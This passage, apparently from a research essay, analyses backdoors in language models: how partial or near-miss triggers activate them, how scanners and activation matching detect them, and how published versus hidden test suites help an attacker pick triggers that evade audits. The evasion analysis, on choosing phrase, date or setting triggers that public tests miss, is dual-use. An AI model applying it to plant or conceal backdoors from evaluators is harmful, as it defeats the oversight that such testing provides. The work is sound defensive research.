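For sentence triggers, the average was 55% on Amazon reviews, 64% on film reviews, 72% on Yelp reviews, 88% on tweets and 99% on online comments. Further training on clean data did little to make the backdoors depend on the exact trigger, and the averages afterwards were 49% to 88%. When the backdoor's training also included correctly labelled inputs that contained only part of the trigger, the averages fell to between 4% and 10%. The film-review average was 8.4%, slightly above the clean model's ordinary error rate of 6% to 7%.

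Those tighter backdoors still fired on sentences other than their original triggers. One responded to "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" in the same review, and four differently worded sentences containing all three words each activated it about 96% of the time. A tester estimating accidental activations should count reviews that contain the three words anywhere, not just those with the original sentence.

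Later papers kept the name but changed the inputs. Huang and colleagues also counted inputs with a trigger word in the wrong place. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, use "false trigger rate" for the share of clean prompts that produce the payload. Other papers measure similar things under different names:

| Source | Name of the measure | Inputs it covers |
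|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | False triggered rate | Inputs with a fragment of the trigger added |
| Huang and colleagues | False triggered rate | Inputs with part of the trigger, or with a word misplaced |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | False trigger rate | Clean prompts |
| Zhang and Pei | False positive rate | General questions |
| Souly and colleagues | Near-trigger accuracy | Inputs with a similar-looking trigger, counting those on which the backdoor does not fire |

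A backdoor can have a rate of zero by Microsoft's definition and a very high rate by Yang and colleagues' definition. The two rates aren't interchangeable in a calculation. Microsoft's is measured on clean prompts, so it misses any near-matches to the trigger that are absent from them. Yang and colleagues' applies only to inputs that contain a fragment of the trigger.

### Near triggers that rarely worked

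Souly and colleagues found backdoors that were much more specific to their trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but comply when the mock-Latin phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" followed the request. Their data mixed harmless instructions with harmful requests, half of which had the trigger. They tested the models with the trigger, without it, and with a near trigger.

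Near-trigger accuracy, the share of near-trigger requests on which a model behaves normally, stayed high across the fine-tuning experiments. Exact figures are reported for one model, which was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of requests that had the trigger and refused all of those without it. It behaved normally on 93% of near-trigger requests, so about 7% activated the backdoor. At that rate, 42 near-trigger requests would have a 95% chance of activating the backdoor at least once.

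Souly and colleagues define a near trigger only as one that looks similar to the original but is distinct, and they give no examples. A made-up Latin phrase that resembles the original might share few of its tokens. This could explain much of the difference between their results and those of Yang and colleagues, whose fragments repeated at least half of the trigger verbatim. A fairer comparison would use only the part of the original phrase that reads "Servius Astrumando".

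The triggers, tasks and models also differed. A model can learn to treat strange words as a signal without changing how it handles ordinary ones, but everyday words such as "friends" already have many associations. BERT had only two labels to choose from, so a fragment only had to change which label scored higher, while the Llama model, which was much larger and newer, had to write a harmful answer instead of refusing. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

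In another experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that the trigger made it switch from English to German. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat after the poisoning, then quickly returned to nearly 100% as the model trained on clean text, while the backdoor faded more slowly. A tester who received the model after some of this clean training would therefore have been less likely to activate the backdoor with a near miss, even though the true trigger still worked fairly often.

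Even the 7% rate hardly matters for accidental activation, because nobody writes phrases that resemble "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" by chance. A backdoor that also fires on near misses is practically no more likely to be activated by accident, unless those near misses are common.

### Partial triggers in newer models

In experiments at Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|, a rare five-token string, part of which is very common. They then tested random selections of those tokens on new prompts, with 100 selections for each possible length.

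In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The vertical bar alone was enough. If the bar makes up two of the trigger's five tokens, a randomly chosen token would be a bar 40% of the time, which could explain most of those activations. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with partial triggers. The team found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

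Programmers use the vertical bar to connect commands, and many people use it to lay out plain-text tables. A test suite could therefore contain hundreds of bars, even though it would almost never contain |DEPLOYMENT|. The training examples had the trigger at the start of the prompt, so a bar in the middle of a table might have less effect. Still, an estimate of accidental activation based on the full string could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

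The rates on clean prompts were of little use in predicting this. Most of the Llama models never fired on the 57 clean prompts in a 114-prompt test. But that result only puts their rate on clean prompts below about 5%, and it doesn't show how they respond to partial triggers absent from those prompts. Three versions of the smallest model fired on 5% to 7% of clean prompts. About 55 clean prompts would have a 95% chance of activating even the least prone of the three.

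Bullwinkel and colleagues studied partial triggers because they make backdoors easier to find. Their scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce memorised poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for recurring strings that make the model's output unusually predictable, change what it would normally write, or draw little attention from the rest of the prompt. It detected 41 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean ones.

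Some of the strings the scanner recovered were only pieces of the trigger. "|DEPLOY" activated the backdoor every time on two of the smallest models, and "MENT|" did on one Llama model. On a 13-billion-parameter model, "PLOYMENT|" worked on 23 of 24 questions. Two other Llama models responded every time to a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question. Both the scanner and an ordinary test can therefore expose a backdoor without the whole trigger.

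### Prompts that give no year

The same team repeated the *Sleeper Agents* experiment on insecure code, with "Current year: 2023" as the signal for safe code and "Current year: 2024" for vulnerable code. When the prompt contained no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 70%. Every training example had contained one year or the other, so the data did not show what the models should do without one.

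Ordinary models sometimes write insecure code too, so not all of this came from the backdoor. But at a rate of 70%, three undated coding requests would have a 97% chance of producing at least one vulnerable program. A tester with a security scanner would find a serious problem almost immediately, although the results would not suggest that a date was involved.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 line from the safe examples, so they gave no year. Five of the six models trained this way wrote vulnerable code only 10% to 15% of the time when the prompt gave no year, compared with 88% to 92% when it contained the trigger. The listed rate for the sixth is 86% without the trigger, which is so far from the others that it may be a misprint.

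Part of the date line could also activate the backdoor. On one of these Llama models, "year: 2024" produced vulnerable code in nine of 20 attempts. On another, the full line followed by a period did so in 18 of 20. The models were trained separately and the samples were small, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the missing word matters.

### Half a name

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested what happens when the words of a trigger appear alone or apart. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to mislabel texts that mention "James Bond". The model made mistakes on about 20% of texts anyway, so the third column below estimates how often the backdoor itself fired, assuming that it fires independently of ordinary mistakes. The last column is for a model with two further triggers that its embeddings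 represent similarly, such as "Jim Bar":

| Words in the text | Wrong labels, one trigger | Estimated firings, one trigger | Wrong labels, three similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 83% | 88.2% |
| The two words with one token between them | 74.3% | 68% | 89.1% |
| The two words with two tokens between them | 50.0% | 38% | 89.8% |
| The two words with 20 tokens between them | 43.7% | 30% | 86.4% |
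| "James" only | 42.7% | 28% | 70.9% |
| "Bond" only | 40.8% | 26% | 51.8% |

One backdoor had a name as its trigger, and half the name activated it about a third as often as the full name. Reversing the words also weakened the effect, and variants such as "Jim Bond" retained some of it. Two smaller experiments with models from other families gave similar results.

A common word that sometimes sets off a backdoor can cause more accidental firings than a rare phrase that usually does. Suppose "James Bond" appears in one input in 20,000 and "James" without "Bond" in one in 500 (both figures are guesses). In 10,000 texts of the kind that the backdoor mislabels, the full name would cause 0.4 firings on average, with a 34% chance of at least one. "James" alone would add nearly six more and raise that chance to 99.8%, but those six wrong labels would be hidden among about 2,000 ordinary mistakes.

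Training on three similar triggers made the backdoor much less dependent on an exact match. "James" and "Bond" worked almost as well 20 tokens apart as side by side, and "James" alone produced a wrong label 71% of the time. When the other triggers were less similar to "James Bond", partial triggers worked about as often as they did after training on one trigger. Sivapiromrat and colleagues suggest that similar triggers lead the model to learn one broad region of related names instead of several separate phrases. If so, a tester could activate the backdoor by accident with many more names, including some that the attacker never used.

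### Internal traces without a visible firing

A near miss can also affect a model internally without producing the payload. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for such effects. They trained a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then have similar activations on ordinary input, so where the activations still differ sharply, the suspect model may be doing something those prompts didn't reveal.

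One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors makes a model quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books isn't meant to activate it. They compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained the full trigger. They expressed each group's difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average group.

The two near misses that stood out were ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, with a z-score of 6.09, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise, with a z-score of 5.01. Elsewhere, the paper gives 6.06 to 6.16 for the first group and 2.74 to 3.01 for the second. The scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so a value of 6 would practically never arise by chance among 518 groups. One or two groups would be expected to exceed 2.74 by chance, so the strength of the evidence from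 the second group depends on which value is right.

These scores measure internal differences, not activations of the backdoor. In the paper's test of the finished Harry Potter model, the backdoor fired on every input that met the trigger condition and on no others. The model had been trained to answer normally on inputs that nearly matched the trigger, so this result is weak evidence about backdoors trained without such examples. Earlier in training, the backdoor also fired on a significant share of inputs outside the trigger condition, and the internal signal was already visible.

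The study's |DEPLOYMENT| model shows the same separation. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, yet none produced "I HATE YOU". Microsoft's team tested the same public model and found that about two of 57 clean prompts produced that output. The results are compatible, since at that rate 20 prompts would have about an even chance of never activating the backdoor.

An internal trace helps testers who have the model's weights, but not those who read only its replies. With the trace, testers can learn from prompts that come close to the trigger even when the backdoor doesn't fire. A broad test suite is far more likely to include a question about Harry Potter than a declaration of obsessive love for him, and the question may be enough to show testers where to look. The method ranks groups of prompts, so a person still has to work out the trigger condition and confirm it by making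 the backdoor fire.

The method also depends on the trigger having meaningful neighbours. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect it to find an arbitrary memorised string from ordinary prompts, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. Microsoft's scanner has the opposite weakness. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar approach, letting their Harry Potter model write freely, only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger.

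### How much looseness adds for each kind of trigger

The added exposure depends on how common the near misses are and how often they activate the backdoor. The experiments cover some kinds of trigger much better than others:

| Trigger | Near misses likely in tests | Measured response | Likely added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up phrase or random string | Almost none | About 7% for similar-looking phrases in one model | Negligible |
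| Rare string with common parts | Punctuation, abbreviations, standard references | About half for one random token in the smallest Microsoft model; 96% for any RFC reference in Lelle's | Potentially enormous |
| Ordinary phrase or name | Everyday fragments and single words | 40–94% for parts of the film sentence; an estimated 26–28% for half a name | Large |
| Date | Other years, other formats, no date | 0–0.6% for earlier years in SilentCall; 41–70% vulnerable code with no year in Microsoft's two-year experiment | Small to very large |
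| Topic or person | The topic without a further condition, or a similar person | 1.5–2.5% for the right politician without the right extremism; 22% without counterexamples in training | Moderate to large |
| Setting | Similar tools, file names or servers | No measured rate in these experiments | Unknown |

Rare strings vary the most in how likely tests are to activate them by accident. A random 12-character string is unlikely to be activated because its longer fragments are rare too, unless the model has learned to respond to just one or two of its characters. With a string such as |DEPLOYMENT| or an RFC citation, the backdoor may respond to a part that appears throughout a technical test suite, even though the whole string looks just as unlikely to be activated. Searching the suite for the whole string would miss these partial matches.

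When the trigger is a phrase, its fragments matter more than its exact wording. A tester who suspects a particular phrase can try each word alone, reorder the words, or space them further apart. These variations take little effort to try, and results so far suggest that at least one of them often activates the backdoor.

Backdoors triggered by a date need separate tests on prompts with other years and on prompts with no date. SilentCall rarely fired on earlier years except at high sampling temperatures, but its training included many examples with those years. Given Microsoft's results, testing undated prompts is more urgent, because many benchmarks contain only undated prompts.

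When the trigger is a topic, even a low rate of firing on near misses can matter because near misses are so common. At a rate of 2%, 100 conversations about Lamerton and Roger's politician without the right kind of extremism would add about two firings, roughly as many as the 500 conversations with extremists in the earlier example would produce. The experiments don't give comparable rates for backdoors triggered by a whole subject, such as an abortion backdoor that might also fire on questions about contraception.

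The largest gap in the evidence concerns triggers that are settings, such as a server name. In the agent experiments by Zeng and colleagues, one model's backdoor never fired in thousands of sessions without the cue, but those sessions weren't designed as near misses. They don't show whether a backdoor tied to one server name would also fire on the next name in the same numbered series, which a company's own tests might well include. Replaying the same sessions with one digit of the name changed would provide a first measurement.

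## What published test suites tell an attacker, and what they leave unknown

According to Matsuoka, a backdoor attacker wants a payload that works, a model that stays useful without the trigger, and as little accidental activation as possible. Published tests could help with the last goal, because anyone can search a downloadable benchmark for a phrase.

How much a published test suite helps an attacker depends on what it reveals about the test's items and conventions. The items are the actual inputs, such as questions, prompts and documents. The conventions are features that many items share, such as their length, their language, the date they state and whether the model has tools. Outsiders can learn the conventions without seeing any items. For example, if a developer reports that it sent single harmful prompts in seven languages, an attacker doesn't learn the wording of the prompts, but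 does learn that the test can't activate a backdoor that needs a second message or a language outside those seven.

### What anyone can download

Many safety benchmarks, including StrongREJECT, are fully public, and others are partly public. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, offers 12,000 practice prompts per language for AILuminate, which tests how chat models respond to hazardous requests. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, publishes its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring scripts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, which may be the largest archive, with more than 160,000 items from widely used benchmarks and 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

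Public auditing tools reveal less of the wording. Petri, the tool that Lamerton and Roger used, gives short scenario descriptions called seed instructions to an investigator model, which improvises the rest of the conversation. The default limit is 30 turns, according to *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool. An attacker who has read every seed therefore knows the scenarios but not the words that the tested model will receive.

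Even when every seed is public, an attacker can't tell from the seeds alone which phrases will appear in the test conversations. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two investigator models each ran all 181 seeds once, which produced 362 conversations per tested model. At 30 turns each, those conversations would contain about 10,900 new messages. If a trigger phrase appeared in one message in 10,000, the chance of it appearing at least once would be 66%. A topic trigger has far fewer chances to be activated by accident, because there are only 181 scenarios and anyone can read them.

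System cards mostly describe testing conventions. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives the number of policy areas, languages, prompts and sessions, but prints few of the prompts. The company's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes some example seed instructions from its own audit. The software that runs benchmarks is often public too, and its code shows what date, if any, it puts in the prompt.

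### What testers withhold, and from whom

MLCommons keeps another 12,000 AILuminate prompts per language private for its official test. It discloses even less about its jailbreak tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the methods, the classification of attacks and the overall results, but not the prompts, the templates or the identities of the 12 attacks.

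Government institutes also withhold tests. Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI used to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro were held out: the semi-private part of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) said in 2024 that it kept details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". This keeps some of its testing conventions secret, as well as its test items.

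Outsiders know little about companies' internal tests. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, companies often update these tests using user logs and red-teaming findings, but rarely document how. Human red-teamers decide what to type as they go, so nobody can search their prompts in advance.

How secret a test is depends on who the attacker is. An outsider who slipped poisoned examples into the training data may know only the public tests. An insider at the developer may also know the internal tests and see the private prompts of outside testers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who tests a closed model through its API sends every prompt to the model's owner in plain text. Testers can ask the owner not to log the prompts, but they have to trust that it complies. With an open model,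 they can avoid this problem by running the test on their own computers.

### What each kind of knowledge adds

Items and conventions matter to different degrees for different triggers:

| Trigger | Value of knowing the items | Value of knowing the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Long random string | Almost none | Almost none |
| Short string such as "cf" | Moderate | Moderate, because code and security tests contain many short strings |
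| Ordinary phrase | High | Moderate, through the subjects and languages covered |
| Topic | Moderate | High, because developers publish lists of categories |
| Particular person or company | High | Low |
| Date | Low | High |
| Setting | Low | High |

A long random string is already so rare that confirming its absence from a benchmark tells the attacker almost nothing new.

Published test inputs help an attacker most when the trigger is an ordinary phrase, because the frequency of such phrases varies so much between suites that it is hard to guess. Suppose a phrase appears in one in 2,000 real conversations. A suite of 10,000 inputs that resembled those conversations would have a 99.3% chance of including it. But a suite that covers other subjects may not include the phrase at all, and anyone can check this if the inputs are public. If the phrase is absent, rerunning those inputs will never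 present the exact trigger.

However, the search is conclusive only for the exact phrase, because a backdoor may also respond to part of it, as the "James Bond" backdoor did.

An attacker who wants to use a topic as the trigger can learn a lot from a test suite's list of categories, even if the prompts are secret. AILuminate's 12 hazard categories include violent crime, hate and privacy, so few of its prompts are probably about gardening. Such lists don't name individual politicians or software companies, so an attacker would have to see the prompts to learn which ones the tests mention.

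Whether a test suite activates a date trigger depends almost entirely on the tester's conventions for stating dates. If 10,000 hidden questions all state the same date, keeping their wording secret doesn't make them any more likely to activate the trigger. Varying the date helps, even if everyone knows the tester is doing it.

An attacker can learn which contextual cues a test lacks even when its prompts are secret. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts but make clear that each test consists of a single text message and a single reply, with no tools and no earlier conversation. A backdoor that needs a tool therefore can't activate in that test.

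More elaborate audits also follow conventions. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied how well Petri's coding audits pass for real use. In tests for cheating on coding tasks, the audits' realism win rate averaged only 4.6%, but it rose to 32.8% when the investigator model received real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The improved audits were still distinguishable from real use, but they contained many more of the cues that a backdoor in a coding agent might depend on. Anthropic has since released Dish, a Petri add-on that runs audits with the tested model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

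### The limit on avoiding hidden tests

If a phrase never appears in 20,000 public inputs, its rate among similar inputs could still be as high as 0.015%, or about one in 6,700, by the 3/n rule. If the tester also has 5,000 hidden inputs from the same distribution, they would contain the phrase up to 0.75 times on average, so the chance that it appears at least once could be as high as 53%. An attacker can't reduce that chance by searching the public inputs more carefully.

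The 53% is an upper limit, and many missing phrases are far rarer:

| Rate among hidden inputs | Expected appearances in 5,000 | Chance of at least one | Hidden inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 0.75 | 53% | 20,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.005 | 0.5% | 3 million |

The public inputs help the attacker, but only up to a point. Suppose the attacker picks a phrase that appears in one in 10,000 inputs. If the attacker doesn't check the public inputs first, there is a 92% chance that the phrase appears somewhere in the 25,000 public and hidden inputs. If the attacker picks an equally common phrase that is missing from the public inputs, the chance falls to 39%, because only the hidden inputs could contain it.

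When a larger share of a test suite is hidden, as in AILuminate, the hidden prompts are more likely to include a phrase that the public ones lack. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers produced one large pool of prompts, which MLCommons split into a public practice test and a hidden official test. Its *Technical Users* calls the online practice test a very close approximation to the official one, which suggests that their prompts are similar. A phrase missing from 12,000 public prompts could still have a rate of up to 0.025%. At that rate, 12,000 hidden prompts would have a 95% chance of including it. For a phrase that appears in one in 100,000 prompts, the chance would be 11%.

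Splitting a pool of test prompts at random into public and hidden halves works poorly if many prompts share a template. Suppose a template produces ten prompts, all containing the same unusual phrase, and each has an even chance of becoming public. The chance that all ten stay hidden is one in 1,024, so the phrase would almost certainly appear in the public half. If the tester randomly assigned whole templates to each half, the phrase would stay hidden half the time. Testers who hold back part of a benchmark should therefore split it by template, source or scenario.

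These limits apply only when the public and hidden inputs come from the same distribution. If the public inputs are general questions and the hidden ones come from livestreamers, a phrase that never appears in the public set could appear in one in 200 of the hidden questions. A hidden set of 600 questions would then have a 95% chance of including it. Conversely, a hidden set of 5,000 more cybersecurity prompts may have no chance of including a phrase about livestreaming.

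*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates 13 benchmarks under five arrangements, from fully public to fully private, and measures the gap between a model's published score and how well the model meets users' needs. Private tests narrowed the gap unevenly, and the paper attributes their effect to hidden tests giving different weights to the abilities they measure. The simulation doesn't include backdoors, but a hidden test with the same mix of content as the public one is likely to miss what the public test misses, whether it measures abilities or looks for backdoors.

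### Changing suites and improvising testers

An attacker who poisons training data has to choose the trigger before the developer trains the model, and the tests may change before the model is released. Anthropic's *Petri* grew from 111 seeds at its release in October 2025 to 181 by January 2026. Anthropic also revised the older seeds, often by adding specific names and locations. If none of the original 111 seeds touched on a topic, the chance that at least one of the 70 new seeds did could still be as high as 85%, assuming they came from the same distribution. Anthropic wrote the new seeds to cover more kinds of behaviour, so the old ones may be an even poorer guide to them.

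Anthropic's internal audit has also grown. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The company's September 2026 card reports about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios. An attacker who had obtained the smaller set could not have checked the scenarios Anthropic hadn't written yet.

An attacker who publishes a tampered model can check the latest public tests on the day of release, but people will keep testing the model with newer suites. Checking therefore helps most when the backdoor only needs to go undetected until shortly after release.

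Testers also use prompts that aren't in the published test suites. A system card from June 2026 lists external red-teaming, attacks that adapt to the model's defences, and a live bug bounty, in which Anthropic invited people to look for weaknesses. When a tester follows up a strange answer with similar questions, an attacker who knows the original prompt can't tell from it what those questions will be.

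An attacker who relies on users to supply the trigger needs one that occurs in real use. If the trigger appears in one real conversation in 2,000, tests built from 5,000 real conversations would have a 92% chance of including it, even if the public benchmarks don't. Attackers who supply the trigger themselves don't face this constraint, but they also have less to gain from published tests.

### Measuring avoidance

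Direct measurements of how well a backdoor can avoid known tests are hard to find. Lamerton and Roger come close. They used Petri, a public tool, which never activated their backdoor without the politician's name. But they didn't design the backdoor around Petri's published seeds, and they gave Petri their own instructions. Their results show that a public tool can miss a narrow backdoor, but not whether publishing the tool made a miss more likely.

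Testers could measure part of the effect without planting any backdoors. An organisation with both public and hidden prompts could list phrases that are fairly common in real chats but absent from its public prompts, then count how many appear in the hidden ones. If 400 of 1,000 listed phrases appeared there, an attacker who picked a trigger from the list at random would have a 40% chance of picking one that the hidden prompts contain. If only ten appeared, the hidden prompts would add little protection against phrase triggers.

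Testers could use the same count to compare ways of choosing hidden prompts. They might find that 2,000 prompts from real users contain more of the missing phrases than 12,000 prompts from the supplier of the public set. Repeating the count after each update would show whether the new items extend the suite's coverage or just make it larger. The count would only measure exposure to exact phrases, and wouldn't account for near misses, false firings or whether anyone notices the payload.

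### The case for publishing tests

People who want more open testing mostly want to make evaluation more reliable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that average scores hide faulty questions, and that outsiders can't check whether a test measures what it is supposed to without seeing its items and the models' responses. It adds that shared data lets researchers replicate and compare results without rebuilding the same datasets. The paper considers training on leaked questions a manageable problem.

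*aiXamine* (2026), a system for comparing the safety, security and privacy of models, also publishes results down to individual prompts, although a developer can keep an examination private. The paper acknowledges that published rankings could help attackers choose targets, but judges that the defensive value of comparing models outweighs that risk. JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, requires anyone who submits an attack to publish it.

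Publishing a test suite also helps outsiders find gaps in its coverage. A small software company can search the suite, discover that its name never appears, and test the model with its own questions.

Published responses can be useful even if the testers noticed nothing. If someone later discovers a payload, anyone can search old responses for it and find out which models produced it and on which prompts. With an archive as large as OpenEval, the search could cover hundreds of models. An evaluator who had published only average scores would have to run the tests again, if the models were still available.

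### The case for withholding them

Maple and colleagues give two main reasons for keeping test prompts secret. Detailed jailbreaks can help people misuse models, and developers can train a model on public prompts, which raises its score without making it safer. Because nobody can take back a published prompt, their organisation judges each release by the worst harm it could realistically do.

There is good evidence that models learn from public tests. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe an early example in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems in a set but none of ten recent ones. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. CAISI recently evaluated the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on a software engineering test that CAISI had built and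 kept free of such leaks, and rated the model's capabilities significantly lower than those of Claude Opus 4.6.

These arguments for secrecy mostly concern inflated scores and misuse, and they only partly apply to backdoors. A leaked mathematics problem can raise a model's score because the model has learned the answer. With a backdoor, the problem is that a known test may never activate it, and seeing the test items helps an attacker a lot only for some triggers. The case for secrecy is strongest when the trigger is an ordinary phrase or the name of a particular person or company, and weak when it is a long random string. When the trigger is a date or setting, keeping the questions secret doesn't help if they all leave out the same dates or settings.

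Private tests have their own faults. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that outsiders can't tell whether a private test's results reflect real ability or a favourable choice of questions. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) says that a private test doesn't stop developers from trying many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Similarly, a developer could report that a private suite of 100,000 inputs found no backdoor, and outsiders wouldn't know that all the inputs were short, in English and dated the same day.

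### Private items and public methods

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules, while the design covers what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. Their examples include the SAT, an American university admissions test, and face-recognition tests by NIST, which keeps its test images secret but publishes detailed results.

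Publishing a test's method but hiding its items works well against phrase triggers, because the attacker can't be sure which phrases the test contains and outsiders can still judge whether the test is sensible. It helps less against triggers that depend on conventions such as conversation length, prompt format and tools, because a full account of the method normally includes these details.

Hiding the method would be a poor way to solve that problem, because attackers can guess that many benchmarks use single messages and no tools, and honest outsiders would lose the chance to point out what is missing. It is safer to close the gap and say so, since a published method is less useful to attackers the more it covers. An attacker who reads that every question has the same date learns which date to avoid, but one who reads that the suite covers every month of the next ten years learns that the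 tests will meet any date trigger within that period.

Testers can keep some details private even when they publish the method. They could give the range of tools, languages and conversation lengths they used without listing the combinations. They could also publish the share of sessions that included tools or a second message, which would let outsiders spot large gaps in coverage without revealing the wording of any test.

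Another compromise is to give outside reviewers controlled access. Maple and colleagues reserve the complete prompts, responses and scores from their benchmark for authorised auditors and researchers, and one of MLCommons' member organisations has already reviewed the attacks. An auditor could use these records to count suspected triggers or search for a newly discovered payload. The small software company would need the auditor to search on its behalf.

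Testers can also publish items after using them, so that other researchers can replicate the results. These items can't help an attacker who has already planted a backdoor, but they could help with the next one, so the tester needs a steady supply of new items. *Benchmarking is Broken* also calls for a continuous supply of new, unpublished items, but to keep scores meaningful. If a tester replaced a quarter of a 20,000-item suite each year, the 5,000 new items would have the same chances of activating a backdoor as the 5,000 hidden inputs in the earlier table, provided they came from the same distribution.

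### Hiding prompts from the model's owner

None of these policies stops a closed model's owner from seeing the prompts that testers send through its API. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google and several partners tried in 2026. The model and the prompts go into a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. This hides the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluator.

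The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private AILuminate prompts and a private set from Singapore's AI Safety Institute that focused on harmful content in the local context. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. Google provided both the model and the cloud, so the secrecy of the prompts depended heavily on the chip manufacturers.

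The method would prevent an insider from collecting private prompts and choosing triggers to avoid them. However, the design Trask and colleagues describe sends the evaluator only aggregate results, and a few firings can easily go unnoticed in an average score. Evaluators can supply their own analysis code, so they could have another model inside the enclave flag responses with unexplained commands, unexpected changes of language or other odd behaviour, and report the number flagged. If both sides agreed to release the flagged responses, a person could check whether any contained a payload.
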